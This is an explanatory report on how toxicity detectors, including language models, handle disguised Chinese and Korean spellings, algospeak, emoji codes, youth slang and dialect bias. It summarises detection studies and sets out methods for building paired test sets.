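| Strategy | Alteration | Mild example | Mean recall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain text | | 86% | 72–92% |
| Shape | Similar character | 池 ("pool") → 也 | 69% | 60–86% |
| Shape | Split character | 树 ("tree") → 木又寸 | 69% | 56–83% |
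| Shape | Traditional character | 乐 ("happy") → 樂 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Sound | Pinyin initials | 生日 ("birthday") → SR | 57% | 42–79% |
| Sound | Full pinyin | 大人 ("grown-up") → da ren | 79% | 60–94% |
| Sound | Sound-alike characters | 歪瓜裂枣 ("misfits") → 外挂列早 | 51% | 39–68% |
| Meaning | Characters reordered | 计算 ("calculate") → 算计 | 77% | 64–90% |
| Meaning | Emoji | 杀 ("kill") → a skull | 74% | 58–90% |

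Sound-alike characters and initials were the hardest disguises to detect. Full pinyin was much easier, presumably because it keeps the whole syllable and adds no misleading meaning. Detection varied widely by model, with Qwen-turbo catching 68% of the sound-alikes and DeepSeek-V3 only 39%.

Seven of the nine models caught more abuse in traditional characters than in plain text. They may have been more likely to flag any sentence in that script, harmful or not. CNTP cannot rule this out because its harmless sentences are all in plain spelling. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau write traditional characters every day, so a site with users there should test harmless messages in that script before trusting the high recall.

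All nine models did better on average when the instructions were in Chinese rather than English. GPT-4o, for example, detected an average of 73% of the disguised sentences with Chinese instructions and 44% with English ones.

Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini further on just ten disguised examples. This raised its recall on initials from 51% to 99%, but its false positive rate on harmless text rose from 2.7% to 30.6%. With 40 examples, the false positive rate was still about 31%. One retrained model flagged a sentence in which the writer admired someone who runs five kilometres a day and joked that their own leg would break.

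Putting ten examples of each disguise into the prompt worked better. Recall on initials rose to 92%, and the false positive rate rose only to 4.0%. But native speakers who checked the model's interpretations of the initials found that 60% were wrong. The model often labelled a sentence toxic without interpreting it correctly, which is a poor basis for handling disguises that the examples do not cover.

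Newer detectors still miss many of the CNTP texts. Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, report these miss rates:

| Detector | Share of toxic CNTP texts missed |
|---|---|
| Tencent moderation service | 88.7% |
| Baidu moderation service | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% |

The disguises do not account for all of these misses. Kang and colleagues also tested ToxiCN, the undisguised dataset from which CNTP takes its sentences. The seven detectors missed 52% of those texts on average, compared with 56% on CNTP. Apparently they would miss about half of the sentences even without disguises, perhaps because their criteria for toxicity differ from those of the people who labelled ToxiCN. The comparison covers only toxic texts, so it also does not show whether DeepSeek-R1 is better than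 the others at recognising toxicity or just flags texts more readily.

### Disguises that people wrote themselves

A program generated the disguises in CNTP, whereas Guo and colleagues collected 500 real RedNote comments for their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN. Half are offensive, and half are harmless comments with the same kinds of sound substitution, whether from wordplay or typing errors. In 352 of the 500, one Chinese character replaces another. The rest use Latin letters, digits or a mixture. Three native speakers labelled every comment, and the researchers removed any that might be unclear outside its conversation.

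OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1, 0.672. It caught 136 of the 250 offensive comments (54%) and wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless ones (8%). A detector that flagged all 500 comments would have had almost the same F1, 0.667, so F1 alone is a poor measure of performance here. GPT-4o caught fewer of the offensive comments (44%) but wrongly flagged only six harmless ones.

Character-for-character substitution was the hardest kind of disguise. Qwen2.5-72B reached an F1 of 0.574 on it, but 0.891 on comments that used Latin letters. The dataset has no plain versions of the comments, so it cannot show how much of this difficulty comes from the disguise.

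When Guo and colleagues told five ordinary language models to analyse each comment step by step before deciding, recall fell for all five, and GPT-4o's F1 dropped from 0.597 to 0.533. GPT-4o took the comment about the sheltered building literally, reported no sound-alikes and classified the comment as harmless. The instructions made it justify its first reading more thoroughly but didn't prompt it to look for another. Reasoning itself may not be the problem, since the two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, had the best F1 scores.

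A romanised hint helped more. The researchers converted each comment to pinyin without tone marks and gave the model both versions. For the comment about the building, the pinyin is identical to that of the insult, so it shows the model the sound that the characters disguise. GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.651 and Qwen2.5-32B's from 0.627 to 0.668. The researchers describe this as recovering much of the lost accuracy, and the hints more than offset the damage from step-by-step prompting. The absolute gain was modest, however. GPT-4o caught 16 more offensive comments, wrongly flagged three more harmless ones, and still missed half of the abuse. Toneless pinyin also leaves some approximate matches unresolved, because *n* and *l* remain different letters.

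Newer models are still better at labelling disguised texts than at understanding them. Lin and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,099 playful or toxic disguised texts, some collected online and some written for the purpose. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.728 for toxicity and GPT-5.2 had 0.698. When asked to translate the texts into standard Chinese, DeepSeek-V3.2 got only 45% fully right. Testers can learn more by asking for a translation along with the label, because a correct label with a wrong translation may be a lucky guess.

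### Altered shapes cause false alarms too

Unlike CNTP, SinoGlyphBench alters harmless text as well as toxic text. It splits characters or imitates them with foreign symbols in 980 items, and tests 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two human annotators correctly identified 99% of the characters behind 572 altered forms without seeing any surrounding text.

The share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless texts they flagged rose by 4.7 points. A site that flagged texts more readily to make up for the misses would therefore add to the extra false alarms the odd spelling had already caused. When the alterations covered the whole message, the share of harmful texts missed rose by 12.5 points.

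When the models received text, they kept 76% of their correct decisions with foreign symbols and 84% with split characters. When models that accept pictures received an image of the message, they kept 81% with foreign symbols and 78% with split characters. An image preserves the resemblance between カロ and 加, whereas a tokenizer passes on two unrelated Japanese letters. Warning the models in the prompt that writers might have disguised characters helped by only about one point with text input.

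### What otome fans on Weibo write

CNTP has roughly equal numbers of each disguise, which no real site does. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, the September 2026 study of romance-game fans, tested seven detectors on 2,255 real Weibo posts. Two annotators, who had each been players for more than six years, labelled the posts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
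| COLD, a classifier trained on Chinese | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Perspective API | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The four language models at the bottom received a definition of toxicity and five examples from these communities, which the other three detectors did not. The researchers also chose the prompt, and Perspective's threshold of 0.28, by their results on the labelled posts, so those scores probably overstate performance somewhat. Even with the prompt, the small DeepSeek-R1 model did worse than OpenAI's moderation service.

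DeepSeek-V3 then labelled all 239,880 Weibo posts and named the words that made each post toxic, which produced 4,013 distinct toxic expressions. The study's figure of nearly 40% for disguised abuse is a share of these expressions. The share of toxic posts is much higher, with 16,700 of 24,311 (69%) containing slang or another form of evasion. The share of expressions indicates how many entries a lexicon would need, and the share of posts indicates how much of the toxic content those entries might affect.

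The Reddit half of the study suggests how much the writing system matters. Only about two of the 606 toxic English expressions used a sound or visual swap, compared with about 200 of the 4,013 Chinese ones. Abbreviations were nearly as common in English (5.11%) as in Chinese (6.58%).

The Weibo counts rely on labels from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which missed a fifth of the toxic posts in the labelled sample, often because of sound-alikes, abbreviated profanity or allusions that only fans would catch. The true share of disguised expressions is probably higher than reported, and the researchers treat their percentages as lower bounds. They also propose updating the word list weekly.

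The evasive posts had more reposts as well as more comments, averaging 24.64 reposts against 10.98 for other toxic posts. This difference does not show that the disguise attracted readers. People fluent in fan slang may have more followers, and slang may be most common in quarrels that already have an audience. A few very popular posts could also raise an average considerably.

### Taking Korean syllables apart

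A Korean syllable block contains a first consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. The word 바보 (*babo*, "fool") has two blocks, *ba* and *bo*. A writer can move the second *b* to the end of the first block and put the silent letter ㅇ in its place, giving 밥오, which sounds the same. Computers normally store each block as a single character, so the two spellings share no characters, and a lexicon entry for one will not match the other. If the blocks are split into letters, the spellings differ only by the ㅇ.

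Korean writers also disguise words by swapping in characters that look similar. 귀엽다 ("cute") becomes 커엽다 because the first blocks look alike, and 야구 ("baseball") becomes "OF구" because the Latin letters resemble the strokes of 야. A swap table made for English can't undo the second change, since it turns symbols into Latin letters and here the Latin letters are the disguise. Some writers also turn a word upside down, so that 눈물 ("tears") becomes 롬곡.

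Models that read the letters inside Korean syllable blocks have an advantage. In *KOMBO* (2026), a model built this way had the highest F1, averaged over the labels, on three Korean datasets of offensive language. Models that used word pieces split some compound insults into single blocks that mean nothing on their own.

In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) turned such habits into rules and used them to build the KOTOX dataset. They drew the rules from disguised writing on travel sites such as Agoda and Booking.com. The rules fall into five classes: respelling by sound, respelling by shape, borrowing from other languages and scripts, moving spaces or syllables, and inserting symbols.

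The researchers started with 7,555 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral with similar content, and kept 2,294 after a manual check. They made three disguised versions of each pair, combining two, three or four classes of rule, which gave 6,882 items. Each item contains the toxic and neutral sentences in both plain and disguised spelling. The data can therefore train a detector, a program that restores the spelling, or one that rewrites abuse politely, and it includes the harmless disguised text that CNTP lacks.

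For detection, the clearest results come from XLM-R, a multilingual model already trained to recognise toxicity.

| Further training on | F1 on plain Korean | F1 on disguised Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Plain sentences | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Disguised sentences | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Training on plain Korean made the model excellent on plain text and slightly worse on disguised text. The F1 score of 53.7 is probably close to guessing, since random answers would score about 50 on balanced data if F1 is averaged over the two labels. An English detector that had seen none of this data scored about 33, which is what a detector would get under the same conditions by giving every text the same label. A buyer who tested the second model only on plain messages would not discover its weakness on disguised ones.

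Training on disguised sentences fixed most of the problem without lowering the score on undisguised ones, unlike the ten-example training on CNTP. XLM-R had 5,505 training items here, including disguised neutral sentences, so it could not identify toxic sentences by odd spelling alone.

The 89.6 figure measures detection of disguises made by rules also used in the model's training data. Lee and colleagues also collected 144 real disguised reviews, but used them to test restoration, not detection. After training on KOTOX, the language model Qwen2.5 scored 36 out of 100 for overlap with the original spelling when restoring KOTOX sentences, and 22 when restoring the real reviews. Three native speakers, all daily users of online communities, scored 82 on a sample of the KOTOX sentences. A Korean site's own users' spellings will probably be harder for a detector than the KOTOX test set, so the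 site would do well to collect some before relying on the 89.6 figure.

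## Testing emoji codes, code words and new slang

Code words need a different test from disguised spelling. "Accountant" is spelled the same whether it means a bookkeeper or, among some TikTok users, a sex worker, so detecting the coded meaning requires information about how a particular group uses the word at a particular time.

Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, asked GPT-4 to decode algospeak collected in 2022. It recovered all 17 terms with altered spelling, such as "@b0rt!0n", but only five of the seven ordinary words with a new meaning and about 60% of the emoji. Its overall score was 79.4%, which rose to 98.5% when the prompt included an example sentence for each term it had got wrong. Moderation is harder than this test because each prompt told GPT-4 what kind of disguise to expect, and the researchers had adjusted the prompts until they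 worked for more than half of the terms in each class. The model may also have learned many of the meanings from news coverage.

Real messages usually have no marker to show that an ordinary word is code. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tests whether language models can detect coded language in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision.

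### Matched uses of the same expression

"Let him cook" can be friendly or mocking, depending on the conversation. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, give two examples from gaming. In one, players are admiring a skilled builder who is about to win a tournament, and the phrase means "leave him to it". In the other, someone is boasting about a duel, and the same phrase, followed by laughter and three skull emoji, is mockery. A detector that treats the phrase the same way every time will misclassify one of these conversations.

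A test therefore needs harmful and harmless uses of the same expression:

1. Collect real messages containing the expression, with their dates and the messages that came before them. Pair each harmful use with a harmless one.
2. Ask several members of the community to label the messages without telling them the expected answer. Discard pairs on which they disagree.
3. Write a version of each harmful message in plain words.
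4. Score all the messages, giving the detector as much of the conversation as it will receive in use.
5. Count a pair as correct only if the detector flags the harmful message and passes the harmless one.

As in the spelling tests, the plain version shows whether the disguise caused a miss. The test should cover many expressions rather than many uses of a few.

Counting whole pairs prevents a detector from scoring well by always giving the same answer. A detector that flags every message containing the expression gets half of the messages right but none of the pairs. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025) scored language models in both ways on 1,000 sentences with an ambiguous emoji. Each sentence came with two contexts that gave the emoji different meanings. A peach might be a fruit in a conversation about summer food and a sexual reference in a flirtatious one. People scored above 88% on both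 measures. GPT-4, the best model, interpreted 75.2% of the individual cases correctly, but both cases in only 58.8% of the pairs.

If GPT-4's errors had fallen independently, it would have got about 57% of the pairs right (0.752 squared), so the gap between its two scores does not establish that it ignored the context. The breakdown by type of context is more useful to a moderator. Gemini 2.5 got 48.0% of all pairs right but only 28.5% of those that depended on tone or attitude, such as whether an emoji was playful or patronising. However, EMODIS does not test toxicity detection, and GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own.

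### What young people know that moderators don't

Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions used by "Generation Alpha", people born from 2010 onwards. Mehta, who worked on the study while at a California middle school, belongs to that generation. The participants were 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and 24 people aged 11 to 14. They and four language models had to explain each expression, recognise how its meaning changed between platforms, and identify possible harm.

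| Group or model | Basic meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The moderators understood the basic meanings better than any of the models but were no better at recognising harm. Sending messages that a model is unsure about to a human moderator may therefore achieve little if the moderator doesn't know the slang either. The models treated the phrase "is it acoustic" as neutral, although young people use it as an insult that plays on "autistic".

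The young people's lead is partly due to the method, because people their age had validated the interpretations used as correct answers. The young people also saw screenshots, while the models received only the expression and a question. The prompt about possible harm asked the models to identify any safety concerns, so a model would not have been penalized for finding danger in every phrase. The study measures knowledge of slang, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how often any of these models would flag a friendly "let him cook". All four models have since been superseded.

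Who labels the data also affects what a detector learns. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) concerns language that young people find toxic and adults do not. Adults will label such messages harmless, and a detector trained on those labels will learn to let them through. If the same adults also label the test set, the detector's score will not reflect these errors.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied 13,780 Reddit posts about climate change that used coded language. They found that general audiences could recognise euphemisms, but only people who knew the subject could recognise the misuse of scientific jargon. A language model rated the harm in these posts, and its ratings agreed substantially with experts' ratings.

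Community labels also go out of date. Mehta and Giunchiglia trace "sigma" from a personality type to praise for gaming skill and then, in some communities, to a discriminatory label. "Mogging", which means outdoing someone in looks, has moved the other way, into mainstream use. It comes from the same online world as "looksmaxxing", which Scientific American describes as incel slang that has become mainstream. Incels are men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners, often with hostility to women. Language and Innovation's *Intelligence(s) rebranded* notes that Collins Dictionaries made "mogging" its Word of the Year for 2026. A detector trained on the word's use in incel forums may now flag teenagers' jokes.

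Some coded terms change more slowly. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) identifies 13 types of coded term in 1,755 potentially harmful videos recommended to teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, and describes the terms as stable and widely recognised in their communities. A site can keep its test pairs for terms like these and replace the pairs for terms whose meaning has changed. If the labels are dated, the site can tell whether a detector has got worse or a word has changed.

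### Emoji as pictures and emoji as codes

Emoji made up less than 2% of the toxic expressions among the otome fans on Weibo, but they can reverse the meaning of a sentence. To test this, *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduces HatemojiCheck, which is modelled on HateCheck and contains 3,930 short English statements about six groups. Of these, 2,126 are original cases and 1,804 are slightly altered versions of them. Some alterations make a hateful statement friendly, some aim it at something harmless such as spiders or pizza, and others remove the emoji or replace it with words. Three annotators labelled every statement, and the researchers replaced 119 cases that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

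Perspective API's results, based on its identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5, show why a test needs both versions in each pair. The right-hand column gives the share of friendly versions that the API wrongly flagged.

| Use of emoji in the hateful version | Hateful versions caught | Friendly versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a threatening verb | 94% | 80% |
| Replaces an insulting description | 92% | 75% |
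| Follows a hateful sentence and looks positive | 93% | 56% |
| Follows a neutral sentence and looks negative | 73% | 53% |
| Replaces the name of the group | 14% | 0% |
| Replaces the group's name and another key word | 0% | 0% |

Perspective caught 94% of threats, but it also flagged 80% of the sentences in which a friendly emoji replaced the weapon, apparently because of the group's name. When an emoji replaced the name, Perspective flagged almost nothing, although it caught 98% of the same hateful statements written in words. It also flagged 65% of neutral sentences without emoji, such as "My new manager is a woman".

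Kirk and colleagues then trained a model on sentences that annotators had written to fool it. The first round of about 2,000 examples raised its accuracy on HatemojiCheck from 78% to 88%. Recall on hateful statements in which an emoji stood for the group rose from 33% to 83%. Two more rounds brought no further improvement. After the first round, the model still flagged 55% of the neutral sentences about groups such as managers.

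These figures are five years old and describe a version of Perspective that Jigsaw has since replaced. The test also covers only 36 emoji, most of which depict what they stand for, so a model can pass by interpreting a knife emoji as "stab" without having learned any group's coded meanings.

Readers need background knowledge to understand far-right emoji codes. Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe collected examples by hand for VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025). They took them from the comments on one *Daily Mail* TikTok video about Elon Musk's speech and disputed gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration. By 26 January 2025, the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. Some commenters used emoji, numbers and symbols to refer to neo-Nazi ideas. Others used a taco for Hispanic people or a watermelon for Black people. Some explained the codes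 to newcomers, so the comments both hid their meaning from moderators and recruited people.

Most of these symbols have common harmless uses. The best-known far-right number, 88, stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but it can also be a birth year or, in Chinese chat, mean "bye-bye". A watermelon can be a fruit or a sign of support for Palestinians. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe's study provides codes to test, but they did not run a detector on the comments. The study also covers only one video, chosen for its popularity, so it cannot show how common the codes are on TikTok.

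Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Language of Harm*, estimated how well an emoji alone indicates that a tweet is offensive. In 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019, few emoji were offensive in themselves, and the same popular emoji intensified the offence in some tweets and softened it in others. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether tweets were offensive, using 1,000 tweets for each of the main emoji. For each emoji that mostly expresses negative feelings, it judged between 20% and 30% of the tweets offensive. If a filter blocked every tweet with one of these emoji, at least 70% of the blocked tweets would therefore be inoffensive. GPT-4o may miss some codes, which would make the true shares of offensive tweets somewhat higher.

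### How many code words it takes

Replacing every important word with code may get a message past a detector but also stop readers from understanding it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock tried to measure both effects in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (May 2026). They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, all of which GPT-4o recognised as misinformation, and had GPT-4o pick the words that mattered most to its decision. A researcher then altered those words one at a time, starting with the most important. They used seven strategies, including code words, emoji, paraphrase and altered spelling, each at five levels of alteration, which gave 700 items.

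Seven language models did two tasks. As detectors, they decided whether each statement contained misinformation. As stand-ins for readers, they tried to recover the original words. For each task, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which starts high, falls most steeply in the middle and levels off near zero. In its general form it is

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))).

Here d is the amount of alteration, roughly the number of altered words, and U(d) is the share of readers who still understand. The parameter α sets how steeply the curve falls. When d equals β, the exponent is zero and U(d) is one half. Fillies and colleagues use the term threshold of "Majority Understandable Modulation" for the point at which most readers lose the meaning. They also use a curve of the same shape, sometimes under the same name, for detection, where β is the amount of alteration at which the detector misses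 half of the statements.

GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold was 2.7 code words. The fitted curve implies that it would flag about 74% of statements with two code words and 13% with four. In the experiment, 80% of statements with four code words escaped detection. The paper's appendix gives a threshold of 3.7, but with the same steepness, that implies only about 61% would escape, so 2.7 fits the result better. The threshold for paraphrases was 4.4 altered words. With altered spelling, GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of statements at the highest level of alteration.

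Code words were the most effective strategy against all seven models. The threshold was only about 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

The results for readers are harder to interpret. As a reader, GPT-4o-mini lost the meaning at 0.85 code words and recovered a single code word only 40% of the time, but as a detector it still flagged most statements with two. If people read as it did, no number of code words would make a message both widely understood and likely to escape detection. But GPT-4o-mini had to recover nearly the exact original word, and it didn't share any background with the writer. Members of a community that uses a code every day should understand messages with far more code words. A moderator would want to know how many more, and measuring that requires human readers.

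The numbers are also imprecise. Each point on a curve rests on 20 sentences, so the 80% escape rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 92%. Some curves fitted badly. GPT-4o-mini's detection hardly fell with altered spelling, so a horizontal line would have described it better than the logistic curve. The thresholds of 5.1 or 6.0 that the paper lists for such cases lie beyond the five levels tested. The topic also limits the findings, because a detector can recognise a false claim about masks from the words that remain, while an insult may depend on a single word. The experiment did not include true statements written in code, so it has no false positive rate.

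### Which words platforms actually suppress

Much algospeak comes from people who aren't being abusive but believe a platform will suppress their posts if they use certain words. They write "unalived" for "killed" and "seggs" for "sex". In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), YouTube says it has no list of banned words, and Meta and TikTok also deny having one.

At least one platform, TikTok, has suppressed comments containing particular words. In March 2022, journalists from the German broadcasters NDR, WDR and Tagesschau tested 100 words or combinations by posting comments from different accounts. Of these, 19 failed to appear in at least three attempts, according to Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022). The journalists could post the comments, but other users could not see them. The words included "gay", "queer" and "LGBTQ", as DW's *TikTok censoring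 LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) reports. TikTok admitted mistakes and confirmed that it used automatic filters, according to Basic Tutorials' *TikTok uses word filters in Germany to suppress certain comments*, and it unblocked some of the words.

That test covered comments in one country, so it is not evidence that TikTok hides videos in which someone says "kill". The BBC article reports creators' impressions that it does, but no comparable test. It also raises the question of why TikTok would not have suppressed "unalive" by now as well if it wanted to limit videos about murder. When a video does badly, its creator rarely finds out whether the algorithm suppressed it because of a word or viewers didn't like it.

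One experiment in 2022 did compare matched videos. The group Accelerate Change had TikTok influencers make ten pairs about voting, saying words such as "elections" aloud in one version and holding them up on handwritten signs in the other. Tubefilter (2022) reports about 370,000 views in total, with 65% fewer for the spoken versions, which works out at roughly 96,000 against 274,000. Accelerate Change concluded that TikTok suppresses election content, but Gizmodo cautioned against drawing a firm conclusion from one limited study. With only ten pairs, one or two popular videos could account for much of the difference, and the signs may have made people curious.

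People can come to believe that platforms are suppressing a topic when they are not. In August 2025, people in the United States referred to protests against immigration raids as a "music festival" in their posts because they expected platforms to hide the news. The linguist Adam Aleksic told his followers that there was no evidence of this. He argued that the "music festival" videos did better than ordinary ones because viewers enjoyed being in on the code, and that this success persuaded people that the censorship was real.

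A test set should include "unalive" in harmless messages as well as harmful ones, because people also use it to discuss the news, a crime series or a death in the family. A site can test its own rules as the German journalists did, by posting the same harmless comment with and without the suspect word and checking from another account whether each version is visible.

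## Measuring and reducing errors on dialect and regional speech

In African American English, a dialect spoken by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. Normalisation cannot help here because the first sentence contains no disguised spelling to restore.

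Regional vocabulary can also cause a detector to miss an insult that every local reader understands, as happened when Perspective scored the abusive Hindi word at 0.10. A site therefore needs to measure both false alarms and missed abuse separately for each variety its users write in.

### Building a test for each variety

1. Collect harmless and toxic messages from people who use the variety. Include regional insults, friendly swearing and reclaimed slurs.
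2. Ask people who know both varieties to write the closest equivalent of each message in the standard one.
3. Have other speakers check that the two versions mean the same and are equally friendly or hostile. Discard the pairs that fail.
4. Score everything at the site's threshold. For each variety, report the share of harmless messages flagged and the share of toxic messages missed.

Testers should compare pairs of sentences that have the same meaning. Otherwise, they cannot separate the detector's errors from real differences in what two groups talk about or how often they swear. Some pairs should differ only in grammar, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", an example from *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025). Others should differ only in vocabulary. If a detector treats the two library sentences alike but flags "his ass", the word is causing the error,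 and training the detector on more dialect grammar may achieve little.

Suppose a site tests three language varieties, each with 200 harmless and 200 toxic messages, at the same threshold of 0.7. The counts are invented.

| Variety | Harmless messages flagged | Toxic messages missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 (5%) | 30 (15%) | 90% |
| Dialect A | 80 (40%) | 10 (5%) | 77.5% |
| Dialect B | 4 (2%) | 86 (43%) | 77.5% |

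Under the single threshold, speakers of dialect A lose two in five of their harmless messages, and speakers of dialect B are exposed to nearly half of the abuse written in their dialect. This could happen if dialect A shares many words with the abuse in the training data, while few of dialect B's insults appear there. The combined figures, 16% of harmless messages flagged and 21% of toxic ones missed, would reveal neither problem. Accuracy for each dialect would show that the classifier does worse on both than on the standard variety, but not that they need opposite corrections.

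A model can score well on dialect consistency and still be inaccurate. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, defined this measure as 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between the standard variety and its dialects. They had three small language models rate the toxicity of the same statements in 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. The models averaged 96% on consistency, but their ratings, on a scale of several levels, matched people's only 49% of the time. A model that is wrong equally often in every variety counts as perfectly consistent. The measure also ignores the kind of error, so two dialects of a language on which a model is equally accurate contribute the same amount to the score, even if the model makes different kinds of errors on them. Software produced most of the dialect text by translating English or applying dialect rules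 to it, so the result may not carry over to what people write.

Measured error rates differ somewhat between varieties by chance alone. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten varieties that all had a true error rate of 10%. The gap between the best and worst measured rates averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 messages per variety and 4.6 points with 400. An 80% chance of detecting a variety whose error rate is 10 points higher requires about 200 messages per variety, and detecting a 5-point difference requires about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmless and toxic messages.

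The tester can check whether a gap is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the results among the varieties several thousand times and counting how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Messages built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester should shuffle them as a block.

### How bias gets into the labels

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a model built from geolocated tweets and US census data. Workers were more likely to have labelled a tweet "offensive" in one collection (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35) if it was more likely to be in African American English.

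Detectors trained on these labels showed the same pattern. The first wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the authors' term for wording typical of white users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% of harmless tweets, respectively, as abusive. The first detector missed fewer toxic tweets in African American English (1.1%) than in white-aligned English (7.9%), so African American English was in the position of dialect A.

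The 46.3% false positive rate could be too high or too low. "Hate speech" was a separate label in that collection, so the tweets counted as non-offensive include some hateful ones, which could raise the rate. The workers' labels also served as the correct answers. If a worker had marked a friendly tweet as offensive and the detector agreed, the test counted a success, which would lower the rate. A further comparison used Twitter users' self-reported race instead of estimating dialect from words, and found that tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive.

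Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple detector on each of five datasets. They ran all five detectors on samples from two sets of tweets, 1.1 million by people who mostly used African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned English. The detector with the largest disparity was trained on a dataset that Davidson had helped to create. It labelled 17.3% of the sampled tweets from the first set offensive and 6.5% of those from the second.

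Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so some of the difference might reflect a real difference in toxicity. To reduce this possibility, the researchers repeated the comparison on tweets that shared a word. Among tweets containing the form of the n-word that African Americans often use among themselves, the same detector labelled 41.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 34.7% of the white-aligned tweets offensive, a much smaller ratio than in the first comparison. It labelled the white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often, 64.5% against 57.8%. Particular words therefore explain much of the disparity, though apparently not all of it.

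The bias can enter before anyone labels a tweet. That dataset came from a Twitter search for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms. Some of the terms were common in African American English, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. Many of these tweets contained words that the workers later labelled offensive, and a detector trained on them could learn to associate the dialect itself with offence.

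The labellers then judge each message, usually without seeing its author or the conversation around it, and they may not know the dialect. For another of the five datasets, 48% of the workers were in Venezuela, and its creators did not examine whether this affected the labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study by Sap and others, from 2022, which measured how far labellers held racist beliefs. Those with higher scores called African American English toxic more often and saw toxicity in anti-Black language less often, and a detector trained on their labels learns both errors.

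Ghimire found that the disparity persists in toxic-bert, a BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. People can still download it, though its developers now recommend their newer Detoxify library. It gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for 10,000 in Standard American English. Ghimire reports the ratio as 1.8, though these averages give nearly 1.9. Scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high for the African American English tweets, but both were low, at 0.046 and 0.005.

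Ghimire did not match the tweets for meaning and assumed that all 20,000 were harmless, so the ratio mixes the detector's bias with any real differences between the two samples. The median score for African American English was only about 0.05, and a minority of tweets with high scores pulled up the average. Most of those tweets may contain swear words or reclaimed slurs, which would agree with what Davidson and colleagues found, but Ghimire did not break the scores down by word.

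### Reclaimed slurs

*HateCheck*, the set of English test cases discussed earlier, also includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", and a hateful case that uses "queer" as an insult. According to Sabadin and colleagues, all four detectors in the original experiments flagged most of the harmless uses, with accuracies between about 18% and 40%. The two commercial detectors did worst. One of them, SiftNinja, flagged these harmless uses even though it missed nearly all the plain statements of hatred.

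The same four detectors handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

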